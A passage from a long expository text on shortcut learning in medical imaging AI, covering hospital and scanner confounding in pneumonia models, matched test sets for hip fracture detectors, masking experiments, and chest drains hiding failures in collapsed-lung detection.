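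For each test set, the team chose the threshold at which the pooled model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The model then wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the mixed test set and 77% at Indiana, a rate that would make it nearly useless for screening. It also wrongly flagged 77% on the NIH images alone, so developers would have seen the weakness in their own test set if they had reported results separately for each hospital.

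### Why removing the marker would not be enough

A network can exploit differences between hospitals only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Technicians' metal markers make this easy. The body is roughly symmetrical, so doctors cannot always tell the left side of an X-ray from the right. Technicians therefore place a small metal "L" or "R" in the beam before taking the image, which *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* describes as long-standing best practice. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites a case in which doctors operated on the wrong side of a premature baby's chest because the X-ray had no marker, and the baby died.

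Zech and colleagues found that technicians' metal markers often looked different from one hospital to another. They trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the image. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). Heat maps showed that the markers had a particularly strong influence on its predictions.

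Developers could cover the markers with black boxes. Innovations Report's *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* describes a study of arm X-rays in which this moved the network's heat map from the labels to the bones. But on chest X-rays, the hospital remains recognisable without the markers. Zech and colleagues divided the site detector's representation of each image into a grid of 49 regions and checked how well each region could identify the hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image identified it on their own with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions.

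These regions come from one of the network's last layers, where each reflects a wider area of the image than its own square, so some may have picked up traces of a nearby marker. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, removed that doubt by altering the images. They took 100,000 X-rays from each of the four large public collections, saved them at the same size and in the same format, and trained networks to identify which collection an image came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

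| What the network saw | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Lung and heart tissue only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6% |

The last figure is the most surprising, because a line drawing of the organs contains no marker, brightness or scanner noise. Dack and Dai suggest that the organs' shapes may reflect differences between the groups of patients, such as age and sex. If so, removing every trace of the hospital would also remove anatomy that a diagnosis may depend on.

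### Testing whether the pneumonia model uses the hospital

A network that can recognise a hospital might not use this ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal prevalence in men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The third column below gives the result of the earlier calculation for each group.

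| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model's internal AUC | Model's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored internally and the worse it scored at Indiana. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all, the two scores were almost equal. Since the team had changed only where the cases came from, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Internal scores would also be a misleading way to choose a model, because the model with the lowest internal score had the highest external one.

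Learning the shortcut may also have left the networks worse at recognising pneumonia, since the score at Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641. But with so few Indiana cases, the confidence intervals for these two scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730), and the study tested only the differences between each model's internal and external scores for significance, not the difference between the two Indiana scores.

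Giving both hospitals the same prevalence removes this particular shortcut, but developers have to know which groups to balance.

### Two departments in one hospital

Training a model on one hospital's patients and using it only there may not avoid the problem, because a network can also learn to identify the department an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues tested this at Mount Sinai, using only X-rays from portable machines. Their network correctly identified all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department.

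The researchers had not expected this and worked out why afterwards by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Robbins's condition that people know a model's inputs is therefore harder to meet than it seems. These researchers knew that every image was a portable chest X-ray from one hospital, but still missed a difference that was obvious once they looked.

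In this case the difference could have done little harm. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), but nearly all of the images came from the wards, so ranking patients by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. A hospital that used one type of scanner in intensive care and another for outpatients would have a larger gap in prevalence, and recognising the scanner would improve a network's predictions more.

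### COVID-19 models built from mixed sources

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined images from different sources in a way that let a model largely infer the diagnosis from the source. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers that had passed a documentation check and found no model fit for clinical use. Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a model could separate adults with COVID-19 from small children with or without pneumonia by recognising a child's chest. Other developers used what the reviewers call "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from older collections and released under a new name, so the same image can end up in both the training and the test set. In one experiment the review cites,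 researchers excluded the lungs and could still identify an image's source with an AUC of at least 0.92. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported an external test, and in one of those the developers had unknowingly tested their model on its own training images.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes an experiment that recreated this practice by taking positive and negative cases from separate collections. The resulting models generalised poorly and owed most of their performance to shortcuts. According to Physics World, when the researchers swapped the written text between a positive and a negative image, the models' output changed with it. The team told Imaging Technology News that the usual corrections fail when source and diagnosis match perfectly. Every ill patient then comes from one source and every healthy patient from the other, so the data cannot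 be used to separate the effect of the disease from that of the source.

### Cross-hospital results in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons differ on how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital. The worst results come from Rafferty and Rajan, who trained seven network designs on each of the four public collections and tested them on the other three. The seven networks trained on the Boston images had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89 in internal tests, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on the Stanford images, which is close to guessing.

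Good internal scores were also a poor predictor of which network would work on the Spanish images. Two of the designs trained in Boston had internal AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875 but scored 0.860 and 0.485, respectively, on those images. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, although Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the design from chance.

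Internal scores were a better guide in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026), which compared three ways of pretraining a network on everyday photographs before training it on chest X-rays. On 512 by 512 pixel images, the newest method did best on adult patients and kept its lead in tests across hospitals. Some studies of other kinds of scan found only small losses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of only six studies, lists drops from 0.95 to 0.91 for prostate cancer on MRI and from 0.91 to 0.90 for COVID-19 on chest CT.

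A model can keep its AUC at a new hospital and still fail there. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. (The two internal figures differ because each comparison covers only the conditions labelled at both places.)

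The thresholds transferred much less well. The team had set them on NIH images, where this network detected 42% of patients with oedema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, the same threshold detected 1 of 121. The network still tended to score those patients higher than others, with an AUC of 0.83, but almost all of their scores now fell below the threshold. For an enlarged heart, the share detected fell from 41% to 14%. An external test that reported only the AUC would have missed both failures. A hospital can find and correct them by testing the model on its own labelled images and resetting the thresholds.

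Without labels, staff have much more trouble noticing that something is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps would help and found that maps for wrong flags usually looked as plausible as maps for correct ones. Supplementing the model's confidence with a measure of how much a map concentrated on the chest never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. Confidence alone helped modestly, since keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

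An external test can also overstate how well a model works across hospitals. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare chest findings, every entry for one task scored higher on the external test than on the internal one. The external set had only 79 images and a very different mix of conditions, and the organisers warn against concluding that the entries had solved the problem of moving between hospitals. Better labels in the external set can also raise the score. In Hanoi, five radiologists had agreed on each label, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Such extracted labels can be unreliable. When Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 20 pneumonia labels in each of two collections, the radiologists accepted 45% and 40% of those from Boston and 35% and 15% of those from Stanford.

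Further training on local images can recover some of the lost accuracy. According to *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), an earlier study by the same team found that this closed much of the gap in Thailand. But local training can also teach a network local shortcuts, such as telling apart Mount Sinai's two types of scanner.

### What an external test can and cannot catch

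The pooled pneumonia model supports the narrowness argument in one respect. Its score at Indiana was enough to show that 0.931 was too optimistic, without anyone having to inspect the network's parameters or suspect the markers. The narrow task helped because people can ask the same question, "pneumonia or not", at any hospital.

However, the team could not tell the cause from the score alone, because different labels or a different mix of patients could also have lowered it. They needed the experiment with artificial groups to show that networks exploit information about which hospital an image came from. A good score would have been just as limited, because it would apply to Indiana's outpatients and not to a fourth hospital with other scanners and sicker patients.

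Testing a model at several hospitals can miss a shortcut that works at all of them. The researchers who ran the COVID-19 experiment warned that external testing alone may not be enough, because the same misleading cues can appear in both the internal and the external images. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about chest drains and portable X-rays, which are linked with disease through ordinary medical practice. Adding more hospitals to the test would only make a model that relied on such cues look more dependable. If a pneumonia model gave every portable X-ray a high score, testers would have to compare portable X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia to expose the problem.

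## Test sets matched on patient and scanner: two hip fracture models

Comparing portable X-rays only with other portable X-rays is an example of what epidemiologists call case-control matching. Testers choose healthy patients who match the ill ones on some variable, here the X-ray machine used, so that this variable no longer predicts the disease. They can match on many variables at once.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used matched test sets to check a model that detects hip fractures. Some of them had also worked on the comparison of pneumonia models across hospitals, but this study used data from a single hospital system, Mount Sinai in New York.

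### What a hip X-ray reveals besides the hip

The team collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. According to software that read the doctors' notes, 779 of the images (3%) came from examinations that found a fracture. The team also took 19 other variables from the hospital's records. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the examination, such as the scanner model, the department, the technician and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority.

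A network already trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The team condensed these into the ten combinations that captured the most variation between images and fitted a simple regression to predict each variable from those ten. The regressions predicted all 20 variables, including fracture, better than chance. They predicted the order's priority, which reflects how urgent the doctor considered the X-ray, about as well as fracture, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78.

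The scanner model had an AUC of 1.00, so the regression could tell the two most common scanners apart without error. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, wrongly cites this study as a case of scanner identity predicting hip fracture "with perfect accuracy", when the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.

A model may be able to recognise a scanner without using it to predict fractures. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, calls recognising such a cue "cue encoding" and using it "cue reliance", and recommends testing for them separately. At Mount Sinai, relying on such cues would certainly have helped a model predict fractures. Fifteen of the 19 variables had a statistically significant link with fracture. A regression that used only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image made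 no difference.

### Choosing the healthy patients

To test whether the fracture model relied on patient and hospital variables, the researchers kept the model unchanged and varied the test images. The full test set had 5,970 images, 207 of them with a fracture. From it they built four smaller sets, each combining all 207 fracture images with about as many images without a fracture. For the first set, they chose the non-fracture images at random. For the other three, they paired each fracture image with the most similar non-fracture image still available, judging similarity by age and sex in the second set, all five patient variables in the third, and patient and hospital variables together in the fourth.

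They measured similarity with Gower's method, which averages the differences between two patients over all the variables. A difference in category, such as a different scanner, counts as 1. A difference in a number is divided by that number's range in the data. Suppose ages span 80 years, and the fracture patient is a woman of 80 who has fallen and had her X-ray on scanner A. A woman of 76 who has also fallen and was on scanner A is at a distance of (4/80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.0125. A woman of 80 who has not fallen and was on scanner B is at (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, so the first woman is the better match.

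The table combines the published AUCs with counts from the 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues. The last two columns give the share of images the model flagged at the threshold the team chose for each set.

| Images without a fracture | AUC | Flagged, with fracture | Flagged, without fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| Random sample | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
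| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

Every set contains the same 207 fractures, so their scores never changed. The AUC fell because patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients in their recorded data scored almost as high. In the last row, the model does no better than guessing, and the 95% confidence interval (0.46 to 0.58) is consistent with at most a weak response to the fracture itself.

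Testers who matched only on age and sex would have missed all this. An AUC of 0.76 is not significantly different from 0.78 (p = 0.65), so they could reasonably have concluded that the model was not just picking out old people. Most developers could not have matched on much more. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections of X-rays omit the scanner settings and hospital variables that exposed the problem here.

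It is harder to say which variables mattered most. Matching on pain and falls also happened to even out the fracture rate between the two main scanners, probably because staff send different patients to different machines. Some of the drop to 0.67 may therefore be due to the scanner rather than the symptoms.

### What a flag is worth to a doctor

The original 0.78 is still correct, and the model would keep ranking patients about that well as long as Mount Sinai kept sending the same kinds of patients to the same machines. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working on its own could benefit from such cues. But the cues become a problem when a doctor combines the model's output with what the doctor already knows.

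In the full test set, the model flagged 74% of patients with a fracture and 26% of those without, so a flag was 2.9 times as likely for a patient with a fracture. In the fully matched set, it flagged 74% and 63%, so a flag was only 1.2 times as likely. If a doctor who has examined a patient puts the chance of a fracture at 30% (odds of 30 to 70), multiplying those odds by 2.9 raises the chance to 55%, while multiplying them by 1.2 raises it to 34%. If the doctor's estimate already reflects the variables on which the team matched, 34% is about right, rather than the 55% calculated from the published accuracy figures.

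Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who makes this mistake, using a formula that treats the model's output and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the details together, which could allow for the overlap. But counting the same evidence twice mainly exaggerates probabilities, and the AUC does not measure that exaggeration, so the harm to a doctor's judgement could be larger than one would guess from these figures.

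### Which variables to match on

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, found the same danger in matching on too little. He studied foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. He removed information about age and sex from the models' internal description of each image and measured how much worse they became at detecting disease. A drop in performance could mean that the model had used age or sex as a shortcut, or that the disease changes the body in some of the same ways as ageing, in which case the model had used a real sign of disease.

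Matching separates these explanations because a shortcut through age can't help a model distinguish between patients of the same age, while a real sign still can. For an enlarged heart, a small loss remained after Sharma matched patients on age. It looked like biology, but it vanished when he matched them on sex as well. He found four cases like this, which an age-only test would have misclassified. The losses were between 0.002 and 0.008 AUC, and his method can reliably detect only losses of about 0.005 or more. The results therefore support his advice to match on every recorded demographic variable better than they support any estimate of how much these models depend on sex. He also acknowledges that he did not control for the hospital or the scanner. Matching on those variables removed what remained of the Mount Sinai model's performance.

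Another of Sharma's results is more troubling for anyone who relies on average scores. He retrained part of a retina model on a small collection in which the glaucoma patients were older than the healthy people. The model's AUC stayed close to 0.83, but among healthy eyes the correlation between its glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

### A hip model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated their test on a second hip fracture model, and this one passed. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, had trained it on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and reported an AUC of 0.994. In the new test its AUC was 0.99 with randomly chosen healthy patients and 0.99 with matched ones. (Two of its developers, William Gale and Luke Oakden-Rayner, were also co-authors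 of the matching study.)

The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, state that they did not have data on the exact scanner models, so the matching cannot have covered scanner model, the variable most clearly detectable in the Mount Sinai images. I would not give this gap too much weight.

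A model could reach 0.99 by recognising scanners only if nearly all the fractures came from machines that hardly ever imaged patients without fractures. That is hard to imagine when every test patient came from the same emergency department. Even at Mount Sinai, the hospital variables reached only 0.89. The scanner may have contributed a little to the Adelaide score, but most of it must have come from something else, most likely the bone.

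The model passed the matched test but still wasn't ready for use. In their later audit, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on 81 images from Stanford. The AUC was still 0.98, but the threshold chosen in Adelaide no longer gave the same balance of missed fractures and false alarms. In Adelaide, the model also made more mistakes on bones altered by conditions such as Paget's disease.

### Why the two models differed

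| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | About 45,500 |
| Training images with a fracture | 572 | About 4,900 |
| Part of the X-ray used | All of it | The hip |
| Size in pixels | 299 × 299 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Source of labels | Software that read doctors' notes | Surgical records and reports, with a radiologist's corrections |
| What the developers trained | A regression on ten numbers | The whole network |

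Badgeley and colleagues suggest several explanations. The Adelaide developers trained their model on many more fractures. They used a separate small network to find the hip and crop out the rest of the X-ray, including the edges, where markers and text usually appear. They also kept far more detail. Shrinking an X-ray from 3,000 pixels across to 299 reduces a crack five pixels wide to half a pixel.

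The two models' labels also differed. Gale and colleagues started with labels that were about 95% accurate, trained a model on them, and had a radiologist check the images the model flagged but the records did not. After several rounds, the test set labels were more than 99.9% accurate, although the radiologist reviewed only 7.4% of the cases. At Mount Sinai, the software counted a fracture anywhere in the image, and one label covered a whole examination, as in the public chest X-ray collections.

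Finally, shortcuts were less useful in Adelaide, where fracture was more weakly associated with the hospital variables. The developers also excluded hips with metal implants. Surgeons often repair fractures with these implants, so a model could have used them as a sign of treatment.

All these things changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Gale and colleagues also tried pretrained networks that needed smaller images, and these scored only 0.035 lower on their validation data. Low resolution alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.99, though nobody tested those networks on matched patients. Cropping is not a complete explanation either, since Dack and Dai could still identify the source of chest X-rays from the lungs alone.

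The last row of the table usually gets too little weight: the Mount Sinai network was never trained on X-rays. It reduced each image to ten numbers, and the model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A regression on those numbers could hardly have found a thin crack, even with good labels. Badgeley and colleagues chose this quick method because they wanted to compare many models, not to build the best one. Their result is good evidence that a model can get a respectable score from confounders alone, but weaker evidence that a fully trained network would rely on them instead of a visible fracture.

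The narrow task did not determine whether a model depended on the patient's circumstances. Both models made nearly the same yes-or-no classification from the same kind of image, but one depended on those circumstances and the other apparently did not.

A defender of the narrowness argument could point out, with some justification, that the ordinary scores already favored the better model, 0.99 to 0.78, although the two scores come from different patients. But a score of 0.78 could equally have belonged to a model that detected the more obvious fractures and missed the subtle ones. Matching ruled that out without anyone looking inside the network. The narrow task helped because every image belonged to one of two groups, which the team could balance. The team did not have to suspect any particular confounder, but they could match only on confounders that had been recorded.

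### Beans and beer in knee X-rays

A model can also do well at a narrow task even when the image contains no medical sign of the answer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes a 2024 study in which Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The beer score was not far below the Mount Sinai model's score for fractures.

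Such scores likely come from recognising the clinic where the X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of X-rays, identified the clinic from the image with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients differed between clinics. If 60% of patients at one clinic and 30% at another of equal size avoided beans, a model that recognised only the clinic would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.65.

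Removing the obvious cues did not help much. Hill told Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that when the researchers kept a network from using one pattern, such as a difference between sites or X-ray machines, it learned another that it had not used before. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The beer model may have been responding partly to anatomy, since men tend to drink more beer than women and Badgeley and colleagues could predict a patient's sex from a hip X-ray. That would still be a shortcut, but it could work at other hospitals.

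The experiment shows that an AUC well above 0.5 does not prove that an image contains signs of what a model predicts. It does not show that models for real diseases use the same cues, and the researchers write that learning to spot a variable for one task "merely establishes potential" for using it in another. The bean model had only indirect cues to use, whereas a fracture model can use the fracture itself.

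### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

If a model relies on signs of disease, hiding the part of the image that contains them should sharply lower its score. Sourget and colleagues tested this on Spanish chest X-rays. They blacked out the lungs, either along their exact outline or with a rectangle around them, and also made the reverse images, which showed only the lungs. They trained a separate model on each version and another on the full images.

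Sourget and colleagues report the clearest figures for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The model trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were removed and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. These scores suggest shortcut learning, but they have two other possible explanations. Some of the fluid may lie outside the outline of the lungs, and the AUC rose to 0.91 when the whole rectangle was visible. The model was also never trained on images of cut-out lungs, and networks often do badly on unfamiliar images.

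The models trained without the rectangle avoid both problems. They still reached at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.72 and 0.60 for a regression that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. A radiology resident looking at images without lungs found 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in view. The margins of these X-rays clearly carry information that a doctor would not use. The evidence on whether a model uses it when the lungs are visible comes from the full-image model, whose result is more ambiguous.

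On photographs of the eye, the same test gave the opposite result, suggesting that the glaucoma models relied on the region doctors examine. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and check especially how much of the disc is taken up by a central hollow called the cup. The AUC was 0.44 with the disc hidden behind a rectangle, 0.68 for full images and 0.78 with only the disc visible.

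Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the model trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The model was evidently responding to the size of the visible area, and disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Disc size also varies between populations, so such a model could do worse in groups that were rare in its training data. Hiding parts of the image could not have revealed this problem, because the misleading feature and the real sign are in the same place. A heat map would not reveal it either, since it would highlight the disc whichever of the two the model used.

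## Radiologists' review of errors: chest drains in the detection of collapsed lung

ChestX-ray14, the NIH dataset used to train CheXNet, does not record whether a patient had a chest drain, so testers could not match patients on that factor. By reviewing one model's mistakes, a radiologist discovered that drains strongly affect models that detect collapsed lung.

### Why a drain marks a treated patient

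A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air enters the pleural cavity, the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall. According to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, it can follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure, or occur spontaneously, and some forms cause respiratory failure and circulatory collapse if untreated. On an X-ray, the sign is often just a faint line where the edge of the lung has separated from the chest wall.

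Doctors may monitor a pneumothorax or operate on it, but the common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is much easier to see than the faint line, but it usually means somebody has already diagnosed the pneumothorax.

The patients who could benefit from such a model are those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, note that X-rays can wait in long queues and that software could move the suspicious ones to the front. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that X-rays showing a collapsed lung waited an average of an hour and a half for a report at a Munich university hospital, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read an X-ray.

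### What the radiologist noticed

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined Zech's rebuilt copy of CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the X-rays that the model had got wrong and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases in the test set by whether a drain was present.

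Drains were present in 80% of them. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The paper also reports a positive predictive value of 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. These values are weaker evidence than the AUCs because positive predictive value falls when there are fewer cases to find. If both were calculated with the same false positives, a model that detected drained and undrained cases equally often would still have scored 0.90 with drains and 0.69 without.

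Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which one label covers several distinct groups of patients, nobody has labelled the groups, and a good average hides poor performance in one of them. Here "pneumothorax" covers both patients in danger and patients already under treatment. A narrow task makes this problem more likely, because a test that marks each answer only as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" does not measure performance on the two groups separately.

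The failure doesn't show in the average. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and 80 of them have a drain.

| | Flagged | Missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 84 | 16 | 84% |

A hospital that saw only the bottom row would expect the model to detect about five in six collapsed lungs. In an emergency department where no patient has had a drain yet, the model would detect two in five. A model that responded only to drains would detect 80% of collapsed lungs overall but none in untreated patients.

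The table also shows why reviewing the errors works. Patients without drains make up 20 of the 100 cases but 12 of the 16 misses, so anyone who looks through the misses will mostly see patients without drains.

How misleading the average is depends on the share of patients with drains, and the studies disagree about that share. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a different sample from ChestX-ray14, with some labels from non-experts, and counted drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a collapsed lung. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the 80% figure and urge caution about non-expert labels. If only 46 of the 100 invented patients had drains, the same model would catch about 65% of cases overall, and its weakness would be easier to notice.

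### Evidence that the model responds to the drain

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the model uses the drain, because doctors might mostly drain large collapses, which are also easier to detect.

The Munich data count against this explanation. Rueckel and colleagues measured the gap between lung and chest wall in 677 X-rays with a collapse on one side. The gap was wider than 2 cm in 28% of the patients with drains and 32% of those without, so the drained cases were not larger. Another study from Munich, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, found that CheXNet did poorly on undrained cases of every size.

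Rueckel and colleagues also had 293 X-rays of patients who had a chest drain but no collapsed lung, so they could test the effect of the drain separately from that of the disease. They tested a prototype model trained on NIH images. When the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and the others did not, the model's AUC was up to 0.86. When only the patients without a collapsed lung had drains, the model could no longer tell the two groups apart. Olesen and colleagues found the same tendency in their own models, which gave higher scores to patients with drains whether or not they had a collapsed lung.

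Other researchers have reproduced the original result without a radiologist's labels. They trained a second network to detect drains and ran it on the NIH images, and *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports a close match with the figures from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Researchers have since tested a commercial product in a similar way. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable drop in broader models that handle both images and text.

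### Three ways to look for a hidden group

Besides reviewing errors, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried listing the groups in advance and letting an algorithm sort the images.

An expert can list groups in advance by writing down the varieties of a disease that matter and labelling the test images accordingly. The team did this for the Adelaide hip fracture model, which had passed the matched test. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. So even a model that apparently relies on the bone can have hidden weak groups. The team did the same with MURA, a collection of arm X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints. Poor labels may explain part of the low score for worn joints, since only 60% of them were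 labelled "abnormal".

Such a list can include only the groups its author thinks of. An expert who sorted collapsed lungs by size, side and cause would have missed the drains. New treatments can also make a list outdated, and labelling every possible group takes a lot of time.

Reviewing errors needs no list, because the reviewer starts from the model's mistakes. But the reviewer has to recognise what the mistakes have in common. A radiologist can recognise a chest drain on sight and knows what it means for the patient, but nobody would see a faint trace left by the scanner. Rare groups are also hard to find this way. If a dangerous variety of a disease occurs in one in a thousand patients, a test set may contain only one or two examples, too few to form a pattern.

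The automatic search used the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before its answer. The team applied k-means, a standard algorithm, to group images with similar numbers into two to five clusters, then compared the clusters' error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains were present in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Someone viewing the two clusters side by side would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

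The same clustering method was of little use on the arm X-rays. Images with metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and images with worn joints made up 12% and 8%. Clustering can separate only groups that the network represents differently, and a person still has to look at the images to work out what those in a cluster have in common.

### The gap persists at another hospital

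Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, confirmed the problem with models trained on another collection, CheXpert from Stanford. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience learned to recognise drains and labelled X-rays until they had 300 that showed a collapsed lung with a drain. The researchers built three test sets, each with 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs and 300 other X-rays without drains. All of the collapsed lungs had drains in one set, half had them in the second, and none had them in the third. The researchers built the same three sets from NIH images as an external test.

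| AUC | Half with drains | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (internal) | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| NIH (external) | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

In the external test, accuracy fell from 0.810 to 0.744, but nothing about that drop indicates that drains were involved. The gap between patients with and without drains was about twice as large at the new hospital, and testers could see it only because they had labels for drains.

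An external test can completely fail to reveal the problem. If every NIH patient with a collapsed lung had already had a drain, the external AUC would have been 0.811, almost the same as the internal 0.810, and testers would have concluded that the model transfers well.

These results support the concern that Zech and colleagues had raised about drains. Because doctors use drains everywhere, testing at more hospitals will not expose such a shortcut unless someone thinks to separate treated from untreated patients.

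More training data did not solve the problem either. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, all scores rose, but the gap at Stanford narrowed only from 0.104 to 0.080.

This case is mixed evidence that a narrow task makes an opaque model checkable. A review of the errors exposed the flaw without anyone reading the network's parameters or suspecting drains beforehand. But internal and external tests had not exposed it, and the review depended on a specialist with the time to look at individual images. By then, CheXNet had been widely used as a benchmark for about two years.

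### A gap between men and women

A careful developer would ordinarily split results by sex, and in this case doing so revealed a warning sign that people found hard to interpret. Researchers found that models for several chest conditions did better for one sex than the other, even when men and women were equally common in the training data. Later work tested whether breast tissue in the image caused the difference and ruled it out.

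Olesen and colleagues traced the performance gap for pneumothorax to chest drains. They grouped images by the network's internal numbers, much as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had done, and compared the groups where the model did best and worst. The groups differed in how many patients had drains, which suggested that drains were a possible cause of the gap.

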